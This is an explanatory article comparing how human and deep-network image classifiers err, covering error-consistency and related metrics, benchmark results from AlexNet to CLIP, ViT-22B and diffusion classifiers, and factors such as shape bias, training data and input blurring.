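Error consistency ignores which wrong label an observer gives. If a person labels a picture of a bear "dog" and a network labels it "oven", this counts as agreement because both are wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that people would see two observers as more alike if their wrong answers also matched. They compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous.

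The researchers' measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers get wrong. Images that both label correctly would add no information, because those labels necessarily match. The observed agreement is the share of the images used on which the two wrong labels match. To get the expected agreement, the researchers find each label's share of each observer's wrong answers, multiply the two shares for each label, and add up the products. They then put the observed and expected agreement into the usual formula for kappa.

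The two measures can differ. If the person and the network in the worked example each got 82 of the 100 images right and still failed together on 16, they would agree on 96 images (80 shared successes and 16 shared failures). Their expected agreement would be 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.705, so their error consistency would be 0.86, which is very high.

Suppose the 16 images they both got wrong all show bears. The person called four of them dogs, four cats, four elephants and four chairs. The network also used each label four times, but its label matched the person's on only four of the 16 images. The observed agreement is 4/16 = 0.25. The expected agreement is also 0.25, because each of the four labels contributes 0.25 × 0.25. Misclassification agreement is therefore 0, which means that the person's wrong label doesn't help to predict the network's, even though the two fail on nearly the same images.

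If their labels had matched on 13 of the 16 images instead, with each observer still using each label four times, misclassification agreement would have been (0.8125 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.75. Error consistency would have stayed at 0.86.

Such cases also occur in real data. At 5% contrast, one of the lower levels in the benchmark, Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that people had exceptionally high error consistency with each other but comparatively low misclassification agreement. Perhaps people could make out the same pictures and had to guess on the rest. Eidolon II, one of the scrambled image sets, showed the opposite pattern at moderate difficulty. Error consistency was fairly low, but when two people, or a person and a network, failed on the same image, they were unusually likely to choose the same wrong label. The researchers suggest that a distortion can create a "false lead" by making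 an object look like a specific different object.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that pairs with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement mostly came from heavily distorted images, on which both observers did badly. They suspect that the high error consistency on these images reflects the selection of images more than similar strategies. In an extreme case, a test might contain 80 images that anyone could recognise and 20 of pure noise. Any two observers would then succeed and fail on the same images, apart from a few lucky guesses, so their kappa would be close to 1 even if they used very different strategies.

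Misclassification agreement has the opposite weakness, because it provides little information about observers who rarely misclassify the same images. People and networks both misclassify far too few of the same ordinary photographs for their wrong labels to be compared. The measure is also undefined if both observers give the same single wrong label every time, because the expected agreement is then 1.

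The extra information can still be useful. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. Misclassification agreement showed that Inception, one of the CNNs, made rather different mistakes from the other CNNs, and its internal activity also differed from theirs. Error consistency detected this difference less well. The researchers had no comparable internal measurements from people, so this evidence applies only to pairs of networks.

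Klein and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Shashwat Goel and colleagues that combines both kinds of agreement in one number. It calculates kappa on the labels themselves and adjusts the expected agreement for accuracy. In the bear example, the observed agreement would be 84% with four matching wrong labels and 93% with 13. A single score is convenient, but it can't show whether two observers differ in which images they get wrong or in which wrong labels they give.

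### Comparing mistakes by category

Many studies before 2020 compared confusion matrices, which are tables of how often each observer mistook one category for another. Correct answers lie on the diagonal of the matrix, so two highly accurate observers have similar matrices even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If both are 96% accurate, for example, 96% of the answers in each matrix lie on the diagonal.

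Xu, Bikakis and colleagues therefore remove the correct answers before comparing the tables. Their measure, class-level error divergence, asks whether two observers confuse the same categories, and they calculate it in three steps:

1. For each category, work out what share of an observer's mistakes went to each wrong label. The researchers add 0.5 to every count first, so that one or two mistakes don't produce extreme shares.
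2. Measure how far apart the two observers' shares are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. Add up the results over all categories, giving more weight to categories with more mistakes.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and, when measured in bits, 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose one observer's mistakes on bears are half "dog" and half "cat", while the other's are all "dog". Without the added 0.5, the average is three-quarters "dog" and one-quarter "cat", and the divergence is 0.31 bits.

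The measure is the sum of *w*ᵢ × JSDᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of category *i* and JSDᵢ is the divergence for that category. The paper's main text uses the number of mistakes as the weight, so the total grows with that number. Its appendix divides each weight by the total number of mistakes, which makes results easier to compare between tests of different sizes. A larger value means the observers are less alike, so the researchers also define a similarity score, 1 / (1 + divergence), which is 1 for identical patterns.

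Like other comparisons of confusion matrices, class-level error divergence can't show whether two observers made the same mistake on the same image. In the bear example, both observers used "dog", "cat", "elephant" and "chair" four times each on the 16 images they both got wrong. Their divergence on these images is 0, as it would be if all their labels matched, although only four did.

The measure doesn't require the two observers to have seen the same images, so researchers can use it on old studies that published only confusion matrices, or on the 2018 human data, in which everyone saw a different selection. Xu, Dickens and colleagues used it to compare the mistakes people make under different distortions, and found that the similarity of the mistakes depended more on difficulty than on the kind of distortion. For example, people's confusions under moderate blur tended to resemble their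 confusions under other moderate distortions more than those under heavy blur. The researchers caution that some of the similarity between the easier conditions may be accidental, because people made few mistakes there.

### Comparing how difficult each image is

Researchers can also give each image a difficulty score based on many people's answers. If one of ten people fails on a picture of a boat and nine fail on a picture of a clock, the clock picture is much harder. Researchers can then check whether the images that are hard for people are also hard for a network. Error consistency between one person and a network doesn't capture these degrees of difficulty, because each observer's answer for an image is either right or wrong.

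Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) used image-level measures to compare people, monkeys and deep networks. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann criticise this study, among others, for averaging the participants' answers first. After averaging, one person's slip hardly changes the measured difficulty of an image, but the average can hide how individuals behave. Suppose five people always fail on one set of ten images, and five other people always fail on a different ten. All 20 images then have a failure rate of 50% and seem equally hard. Error consistency would show perfect agreement within each group of five and strong disagreement between the groups.

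How closely a network's errors appear to match people's can depend on the measure. CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did very well on the 2018 error analysis, according to Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann. On cue-conflict images, however, its average error consistency with people was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's 0.068 and slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, which was then eight years old. The two analyses also used different images, so the measure may not be the only reason for the contrast.

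## Have networks' mistakes become more like people's?

Networks' mistakes have become more like people's, but much less than the rise in accuracy would suggest, and most of the measured improvement came before 2022. On the 17 image sets of the model-vs-human benchmark, ResNet-50, a standard CNN, has an average error consistency of 0.21 with people. CLIP scored 0.28 in 2021. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.31 as the highest previous score and 0.43 as the average between two people. In that paper, blurring the images before the network received them gave a score of 0.37, and a filter fitted to the human answers gave 0.38.

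### Sixteen CNNs in 2020

When Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency, they used it to compare people with sixteen CNNs trained only on ImageNet. AlexNet was the oldest, and the others included five ResNets, four VGG networks and three DenseNets. Some of these networks classify ordinary photographs much better than others, so the researchers could check whether the better ones also make more human-like mistakes.

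The researchers compared networks with people on cue-conflict images, line drawings, silhouettes and ordinary photographs. Ten people had classified each kind of unusual image, and two had classified the photographs. For every pair of a person and a network, the researchers plotted error consistency against the network's ImageNet accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the points for each kind of image.

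| Images | Pairs | Error consistency as ImageNet accuracy rises | Variation that the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 160 | No clear change | 0.1% |
| Line drawings | 160 | No clear change | 0.3% |
| Silhouettes | 160 | Rises | 25.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 32 | Falls | 21.4% |

On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's error consistency with people was 0.068, compared with 0.331 between two people. This was no better than the consistency of AlexNet, a much less accurate network, with people.

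Silhouettes were the only images on which better ImageNet networks made more human-like mistakes. The networks' accuracy on silhouettes may explain part of this. People averaged 75%, while the networks ranged from 24% for one version of SqueezeNet to 56% for ResNet-152. Compared with a person who gets 75% right, a network at 24% can reach a kappa of at most 0.19, while one at 56% can reach 0.60. Networks with better ImageNet scores mostly did better on silhouettes too, which raised the limit on their kappa. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher kappa, because the network's mistakes still have to overlap with people's.

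On line drawings, the networks with better ImageNet scores were often no more accurate than AlexNet. AlexNet got 29% right, ResNet-152 21% and ResNet-50 14%, although DenseNet-201 got 38%. People averaged 87%. When ResNet-50 is compared with a person of that accuracy, its kappa can't exceed about 0.05, so a score near zero was almost inevitable. That score is still evidence that ResNet-50 processes line drawings differently from people, but its 14% accuracy is already strong evidence of that.

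The negative result for ordinary photographs is the weakest of the four because it depends on only two people and on the few mistakes that people and networks make on such images. The 160 pairs for the other images also provide less evidence than 160 independent pairs would, because they include only sixteen different networks.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and the sixteen CNNs very likely use different strategies, and that the difference was shrinking only for silhouettes.

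### Fifty-two networks in 2021

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested whether newer kinds of networks came closer to people. Of their 52 networks, 24 were standard CNNs that had learned from ImageNet. The other 28 differed in their design, their training method or the amount of data:

- eight self-supervised CNNs, which learn mainly from images without labels;
- five CNNs from a study of adversarial training, in which a network practises on images with tiny alterations designed to fool it;
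- five vision transformers;
- six CNNs called BiT-M, which learned from 14 million images;
- two CNNs called SWSL, which learned from 940 million images;
- Noisy Student, with 300 million images;
- CLIP, with 400 million images and their accompanying text.

People average 72% correct on the 17 image sets, according to Wolff and colleagues. Several of the 2021 networks came close and two exceeded it, but the most accurate networks did not make the most human-like mistakes. The table lists some of the networks in order of accuracy.

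| Network | Training images | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 68% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L | 1.2 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L with more data | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
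| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student was 11 percentage points more accurate than people, but the consistency of its errors with theirs was about the same as AlexNet's. Its raw agreement with people, which isn't corrected for accuracy, was 0.764, the highest of all 52 networks.

The SWSL version of ResNet-50 has the same design as the standard version but was trained on several hundred times as many images. It was 12 points more accurate, but its error consistency was only 0.003 higher. ViT-L became slightly more accurate with more data, but its error consistency fell from 0.222 to 0.206.

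Error consistency can also rise while accuracy falls. The researchers tested a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training and a comparable one without it. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the 17 sets from 54.5% to 50.1%, but made the network's mistakes more like people's, raising error consistency from 0.178 to 0.240.

The 24 standard CNNs all scored between 0.153 and 0.212. CLIP scored well above this range, at 0.281, and the best BiT-M network also exceeded it, at 0.252. CLIP closed about a third of the gap between ResNet-50's score and the 0.43 consistency between two people. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues called this progress "non-trivial" but saw ample room for improvement.

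### Five image sets improved and twelve did not

These averages combine two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, more accurate networks did not make mistakes that were more like people's, and a large consistency gap remained.

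The clearest progress was on sketches. Most of the 52 networks, whatever their design or training, made mistakes that were much more like each other's than like people's, but CLIP and SWSL were exceptions. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues identified the first networks whose mistakes on sketches agreed more with people's than with standard networks', and they describe the best error consistency on the sketches as nearly human-level.

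The 2020 study found no relationship between accuracy and error consistency on line drawings or cue-conflict images, but it used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas the 2021 study used accuracy on the unusual images themselves. A CNN could improve on ImageNet without getting any better at line drawings, and several did. The 2021 study also included networks trained on far more data, some of which were much more accurate on these images than any standard CNN.

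People were still more accurate than the networks on the five sets that improved, but the best networks had become more accurate than people on the other twelve. This probably matters because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. As a network's accuracy rises, that limit rises until the network is as accurate as people, then falls.

The limit can't explain everything, since the networks' scores on the twelve sets could have risen while their accuracy was close to people's. The kind of image may also matter. Sketches, silhouettes, line drawings and blurred images lack most fine surface detail, and in cue-conflict images that detail is misleading. To do well on these images, a network has to rely on something closer to overall shape, as people do. But stylised images also have misleading textures, and they were among the twelve sets on which scores did not improve.

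The researchers noticed the division only when they examined their results more closely. They had not predicted it and then tested it on new images, so it describes just these 17 sets and 52 networks.

A small rise in the average could reflect a large improvement on a few kinds of images or a slight one on all of them. All 17 sets have equal weight, so a network that gained 0.2 on each of the five sets and nothing on the other twelve would raise its average by only 0.06.

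### Scores since 2021

The next large network on the benchmark was ViT-22B, a vision transformer from Google with 22 billion adjustable connections. Its developers trained it on about four billion images, then trained it further on ImageNet. They made three versions for the benchmark, each for a different image size. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a record for each one: the version for images 224 pixels wide was the most accurate on the unusual images, the 384-pixel version came closest to people's accuracy, and the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency.

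Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three text-to-image models. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise. To use these two as classifiers, the researchers added noise to a test image and had the model reconstruct it once for each possible label, using descriptions such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the label whose reconstruction came closest to the original.

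The most recent score for an ordinary classifier in the table below is for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open-source relative of CLIP. Wolff and colleagues chose it because its mistakes were more human-like than those of any other model they had access to. Their paper is from 2026, but the model is a few years older.

All the scores are averages over the same 17 image sets, with the same human answers. The gap is 0.43 minus the model's score.

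| Model | Reported | Accuracy | Error consistency with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2021 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 2021 | 71% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 2023 | 84% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 2023 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 2023 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2023 | 69% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Imagen | 2023 | 71% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
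| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 2026 | 78% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 | – |

Error consistency with people rose from 0.208 for ResNet-50 to 0.309 for Imagen. CLIP had already reached 0.281 in 2021, so about 72% of the rise came before 2022. That share would be about 81% if the series began with AlexNet, at 0.165, instead of ResNet-50, which is near the top of the range for standard CNNs.

Imagen is the only later model in the table that scores higher than CLIP, and its lead is just under 0.03. The version that Jaini and colleagues tested takes unusually small images, only 64 pixels wide. Wolff and colleagues argue that its score comes from this loss of detail and has little to do with its ability to generate pictures.

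ViT-22B's record for error consistency was a tie with CLIP. In the more detailed figures that Jaini and colleagues later published, CLIP and the 560-pixel version of ViT-22B both score 0.281. ViT-22B did come closer to people than CLIP in other ways, including its preference for shape over texture. On cue-conflict images where it named either the shape or the texture, the 384-pixel version named the shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 57% for CLIP. Yet CLIP's mistakes matched people's slightly better than that version's did over the 17 sets, so a more human-like preference for shape did not bring more human-like mistakes overall.

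The three versions of ViT-22B also differ more in error consistency than CLIP and ResNet-50 do. Their scores range from 0.197 to 0.281, even though all three come from the same network, trained on the same four billion images. The 224-pixel version was the most accurate model in the comparison, but its error consistency was slightly below ResNet-50's. Testing only this version would have suggested that ViT-22B's errors were less like people's than ResNet-50's were.

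The benchmark's overall ranking doesn't depend on error consistency alone, so a network can top it without having the most human-like mistakes. In 2023 the 384-pixel version of ViT-22B ranked first and Imagen second, but four other models, including CLIP, had higher error consistency than the winner.

### How comparable the scores are

The 2020 results can't be added to this series because they used different images. ResNet-50's error consistency is 0.068 on cue-conflict images but 0.208 on the 17 sets, so most of the apparent fourfold rise within a year, from 0.068 to CLIP's 0.281, comes from changing the images. People also agree less with each other on cue-conflict images (0.331) than on the 17 sets as a whole (0.43), so the human reference level differs too.

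Testing newer models on the same cue-conflict images is a better way to update the 2020 result. Jaini and colleagues did this, comparing the mistakes of all their models and of people. The ordinary classifiers mostly made mistakes similar to each other's, as the CNNs had in 2020, whereas the text-to-image models' mistakes were more like people's and were grouped with them. For text-to-image models, the clearest difference between people and networks in 2020 had become much smaller.

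Imagen's results also varied widely between image sets, which its average doesn't show. It was about as accurate as people on blurred images but much worse on rotated images and on images that keep only fine detail. Stable Diffusion did better than Imagen on the fine-detail images, although both are diffusion models. Both models' accuracy was so far from people's on some sets that neither could have matched people's mistakes closely on all 17.

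The models in the table also weren't all prompted the same way. CLIP's score of 0.281 comes from averaging over 80 sentence templates for each label. With the single template that Jaini and colleagues used for the text-to-image models, CLIP's error consistency fell to 0.257 and its accuracy from 71% to 55%. Imagen's lead over CLIP is therefore 0.05 when both use one template and 0.03 when CLIP uses 80.

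(The text of the 2023 paper describes this CLIP model as the large version, ViT-L/14. Its table lists the smaller ViT-B instead, with exactly the same scores as in 2021, so the figures were probably carried over from the earlier study.)

Wolff and colleagues also used 80 templates for OpenCLIP, but they gave the model only the 16 category names instead of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which could change its mistakes on some images. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models are therefore hard to interpret, even apart from sampling error.

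### Newer evidence from other comparisons

In 2026, Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models made the most consistently human-like mistakes on both the moderately difficult and the very difficult images in the benchmark. This fits CLIP's high score in 2021 and suggests that CLIP's lead didn't come only from doing well at one level of difficulty.

The results for the other networks are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, CNNs were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, and vision transformers were more human-like on very difficult ones. In the introduction, both results are reversed. Until the researchers resolve this contradiction, readers can't tell from the paper which design makes more human-like mistakes.

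The remaining gap is also smaller in the choice of wrong label. When a person and a model both got a moderately difficult image wrong, several models chose the person's wrong label almost as often as another person would, after correction for chance. These models may differ from people more in which images they get wrong than in which wrong labels they choose. However, this measure, called misclassification agreement, tends to be lower than error consistency, so differences in it also look smaller.

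*LAION-C* found that the best models had overtaken people in accuracy on its images. The paper suggests that further gains on such tests now make models less human-like, because a model can only do better than people by getting images right that people get wrong. Its images differ from those in the benchmark's 17 sets, so its error consistency scores can't be added to the table. But its conclusion agrees with the results on the twelve sets where greater accuracy had already stopped bringing more human-like mistakes by 2021.

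The table also contains no general multimodal models, which accept images and text together and reply in ordinary language. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested several of them on cue-conflict images. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, had one of the lowest shape biases. One version of another model, InstructBLIP, named either the shape or the texture in about 80% of the images, and chose the shape in 68% of those. Larger language models did not reliably have a stronger shape bias. These results concern the models' preference for shape over texture, and ViT-22B's scores show that this preference can increase without bringing a model's mistakes closer to people's than CLIP's.

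A more recent study, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), examined how well models describe scenes. Older models made many more errors on pictures of complex social behaviour than on everyday photographs. Current multimodal models made very few errors on the social scenes and performed close to the top-ranked people. Like ordinary photographs, these scenes would therefore provide few model errors for testing whether people and models fail on the same images.

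## What makes a network's mistakes more human-like?

Blurring images before a network receives them makes its mistakes clearly more human-like, without any retraining. Researchers had earlier looked for the cause in the networks themselves: their reliance on shape or texture, the number of images they were trained on, their training task, and their architecture. The best way to test each explanation is to change only that factor, but many well-known comparisons use models that differ in several ways.

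### Shape instead of texture

CNNs could still name objects after researchers had destroyed the overall shape and left the texture, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but little texture. These findings didn't fit many researchers' assumption that CNNs recognise objects by shape, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into wheels, windows and finally cars. However, sketches also look very different from training photographs, so the networks might have failed on them because they were unfamiliar.

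In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used cue-conflict images to avoid this problem. They used a program to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side, into 1,280 images. All four of their CNNs had classified all the original photographs correctly, so the networks could recognise each object and texture on its own. The researchers asked participants to click on the category they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

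Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. AlexNet chose it 43% of the time, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%.

These percentages leave out every answer that named neither the shape nor the texture, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Suppose a network names the shape on nine images out of 100, the texture on one, and something else on the other 90. Its shape bias is 90%, although it recognised only nine shapes. A high shape bias therefore doesn't mean that a network is good at recognising shapes.

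The researchers then asked whether the preference for texture came from the CNN's design or from its training photographs. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left shape as the main clue to the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, so the design didn't prevent a preference for shape. A different program had made the cue-conflict images, so the network hadn't simply got used to one program's style.

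They also checked that texture no longer revealed the right label. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels and trained on ImageNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of photographs. When it was trained and tested on stylised images instead, this fell to 10%.

### Whether shape bias changes the mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared the standard ResNet-50 with three networks trained to different degrees on stylised images. On cue-conflict images, the standard network had an error consistency with people of 0.068, while two people typically score 0.331 with each other. The network with a shape bias of 81% scored 0.195, which closed about half of that gap, and a network with a shape bias of 35% scored 0.098. The third network's shape bias was still about 21%, and it scored 0.066, no better than the standard network. This suggests that the change in shape bias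 mattered, and that training on stylised images didn't help by itself.

Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy, because the correct label for these images is the one that matches the shape. At the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, the highest possible kappa was only about 0.12.

The comparison of adversarially trained networks is a better test because it covers all 17 image sets. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with adversarial alterations of different strengths.

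| Strength of the alterations | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Shape bias rose with every step, and so did error consistency, although the last step added almost nothing. Accuracy can't explain the rise in error consistency, because it hardly changed at first and then fell further below people's average of 72%, which would normally lower the limit on kappa.

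Shape bias may still not be the cause, because adversarial training changes other things too. It made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Wolff and colleagues cite evidence that networks that better resist adversarial alterations rely more on coarse patterns in the image. If so, the important change may have been that the networks used less fine detail, which in turn strengthened their shape bias.

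A network with a stronger shape bias can even make less human-like mistakes, since a preference for shape doesn't help much if the network often fails to recognise the object. When Jaini and colleagues gave CLIP one sentence template instead of 80, its shape bias rose from 57% to 80%, but it became less accurate and its mistakes became less like people's.

### More training images

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues thought training data had the largest influence on a network's mistakes. Their results include several pairs of networks with similar designs but different amounts of data.

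| Design | Error consistency, ImageNet only | Error consistency, more images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.208 | 0.211 (SWSL, 940 million) |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.182 | 0.237 (SWSL, 940 million) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.208 | 0.240 (BiT-M, 14 million) |
| ResNet-101 | 0.192 | 0.252 (BiT-M, 14 million) |
| ViT-B | 0.223 | 0.209 (14 million) |
| ViT-L | 0.222 | 0.206 (14 million) |

With more training data, all four CNNs made more human-like mistakes, though one improved only slightly, while the mistakes of both vision transformers became less human-like even as their accuracy rose. Some of the CNN pairs also differ in architecture, since BiT-M uses a modified ResNet and the SWSL version of ResNeXt-101 is wider than the one trained on ImageNet. More images may help CNNs, but training on 940 million did no better than training on 14 million, so the number of images doesn't reliably predict how human-like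 the mistakes will be.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to error consistency across all 52 networks. The regression explained about half of the variation. Training on more data than ImageNet and using a transformer architecture were both associated with higher error consistency. The training objective had no clear effect of its own, but the effect of more data depended on the objective.

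This regression is weaker evidence than its very small p-values suggest. It put datasets of 14 million and 940 million images in the same category, "large". It also treated the 52 networks as independent, although many were closely related, including six versions of BiT-M and five of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### Learning without labels, and transformers

Children learn to recognise new objects without hearing hundreds of labels for each one, so self-supervised networks seemed a promising way to achieve human-like vision. SimCLR, for example, learns without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph. The three versions tested were unusually accurate on noisy images, low-contrast images and images that keep only fine detail.

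SimCLR trains on images with alterations such as random crops, colour changes and blur, any of which could have prepared it for distorted images. The researchers therefore compared it with networks trained on images altered in the same way but with ordinary labels. These networks were just as accurate, so the alterations explained SimCLR's advantage.

SimCLR's mistakes weren't especially human-like. The widest version was 68% accurate on the 17 sets and the narrowest 60%, but both had an error consistency of 0.179, below the standard ResNet-50's 0.208. The other five self-supervised networks scored between 0.138 and 0.177.

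Replacing the CNN with a vision transformer made a small difference. The three transformers trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.216 and 0.223, while the best of the 24 standard CNNs scored 0.212.

### Why CLIP did better than the others

CLIP had the highest error consistency of the 52 networks, but it differed from a standard CNN in its data, objective and design. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tried to find out which of these mattered.

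The amount of data couldn't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student learned from almost as many images as CLIP and its mistakes were among the least human-like. But Noisy Student learned from labels that a network had guessed, whereas CLIP learned from text on the web. CLIP might have had better labels, particularly since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

To test whether wrong labels make standard networks' mistakes less human-like, the researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained two ResNet-50 networks on the new labels. One learned CLIP's first choice for each image, and the other learned CLIP's probabilities for all the classes. Neither made clearly more human-like mistakes than the standard ResNet-50, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the cause. Learning from text could still help. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the new labels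 used the same 1,000 classes and lacked the other information a caption might provide.

The researchers also tested a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer. It did fairly poorly on everything except images that keep only fine detail. So CLIP's training was not enough by itself, and neither was the transformer design, since ordinary vision transformers also fell short. The combination seems to matter. To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, researchers would also need a transformer trained on CLIP's 400 million images without the text, which the study did not include.

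### Shared shortcuts

Changing a network's design may have so little effect because networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues derived two predictions from this idea. First, two designs trained on the same photographs should make more similar mistakes than one design trained on two collections. Second, ResNet-50 should resemble a flexible network such as a transformer more than it resembles a BagNet, which can't use most of the image at once.

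The table gives each network's error consistency with the standard ResNet-50, not with people.

| Network | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

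Both predictions were correct on all five sets. On line drawings, for instance, VGG-16 made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50, while a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images made very different ones. Some margins were small, such as those on silhouettes for the first prediction and on cue-conflict images for the second. The two ResNet-50s also differ in accuracy on some sets, which limits how high their kappa can be.

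If this account is right, researchers who want human-like mistakes should change what a network can learn from its images, or which parts of an image it can use, before they change its design.

### Models that generate pictures

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn to predict a label from an image. A generative model learns what images look like well enough to produce new ones. Scientists have long suspected that human vision is partly generative. In 1867, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain infers the likely causes of its sensations, which requires some model of how the world produces them.

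Jaini and colleagues could test the idea on difficult images because text-to-image models had become good enough. They used Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, and turned them into classifiers with Bayes' rule. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label *y* for an image *x* is the one with the highest

*p*(*x* | *y*)

This is the probability that the model would produce that image given that label. Parti can calculate it directly. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the researchers estimated it from how closely the model could reconstruct the image from a noisy copy when prompted with that label. They repeated this with random amounts of noise, *t*, from 0 (least) to 1 (most). They multiplied the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original by e^(−7*t*), and chose the label with the smallest average. They compared the images pixel by pixel for Imagen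 and in a compressed form for Stable Diffusion.

The weighting favours light noise, giving a difference at *t* = 0.1 a weight of 0.50 and one at *t* = 0.5 a weight of 0.03. The researchers think this choice may explain why Imagen did so badly on images that keep only fine detail. The method is far too slow for practical use, because the model has to reconstruct the image for every label.

Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 99%, 93% and 92%, all close to people's 96%. Imagen's error consistency with people, 0.31, was also the highest at the time. Jaini and colleagues concluded that generative classifiers were among the leading models of how people recognise objects.

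They also reported that generative models could reconstruct some visual illusions. Given a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, the models reconstructed a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, depending on the prompt. This result comes from only four pictures, and a model that reconstructs an illusion correctly may still make its classification mistakes on different photographs than people do.

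The researchers suspected that the noise caused the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture more than overall shape, so a model that learns by removing it may come to rely on coarse structure. Across 60 models, those more accurate on blurred images tended to have a stronger shape bias (a correlation of 0.59). To test this directly, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise.

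| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Training with noise increased this discriminative network's shape bias and made its mistakes more like people's. Adding noise to the test images as well increased the shape bias further, but it lowered accuracy and made the network's mistakes less like people's than the standard network's were. The experiment therefore supports noise as a cause of shape bias, but is much weaker evidence that noise makes mistakes more human-like.

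Jaini and colleagues cautioned that their models differed in size, training data and input resolution, so they couldn't attribute the results to any one of these. Input resolution turned out to be important.

### Blurring the images

Imagen received images 64 pixels wide, compared with 256 for Parti and 512 for Stable Diffusion. When an image is shrunk from 224 to 64 pixels wide, each new pixel covers a block 3.5 original pixels wide, so the smaller image cannot show stripes that repeat more often than every seven original pixels.

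Wolff and colleagues suspected that this loss of detail explained Imagen's human-like behaviour. They tested this with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative model, changing its input images but not the model itself. In one test they shrank the images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In another they used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. For the human data, they used people's original answers to the images without this extra blur.

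| Model and input | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

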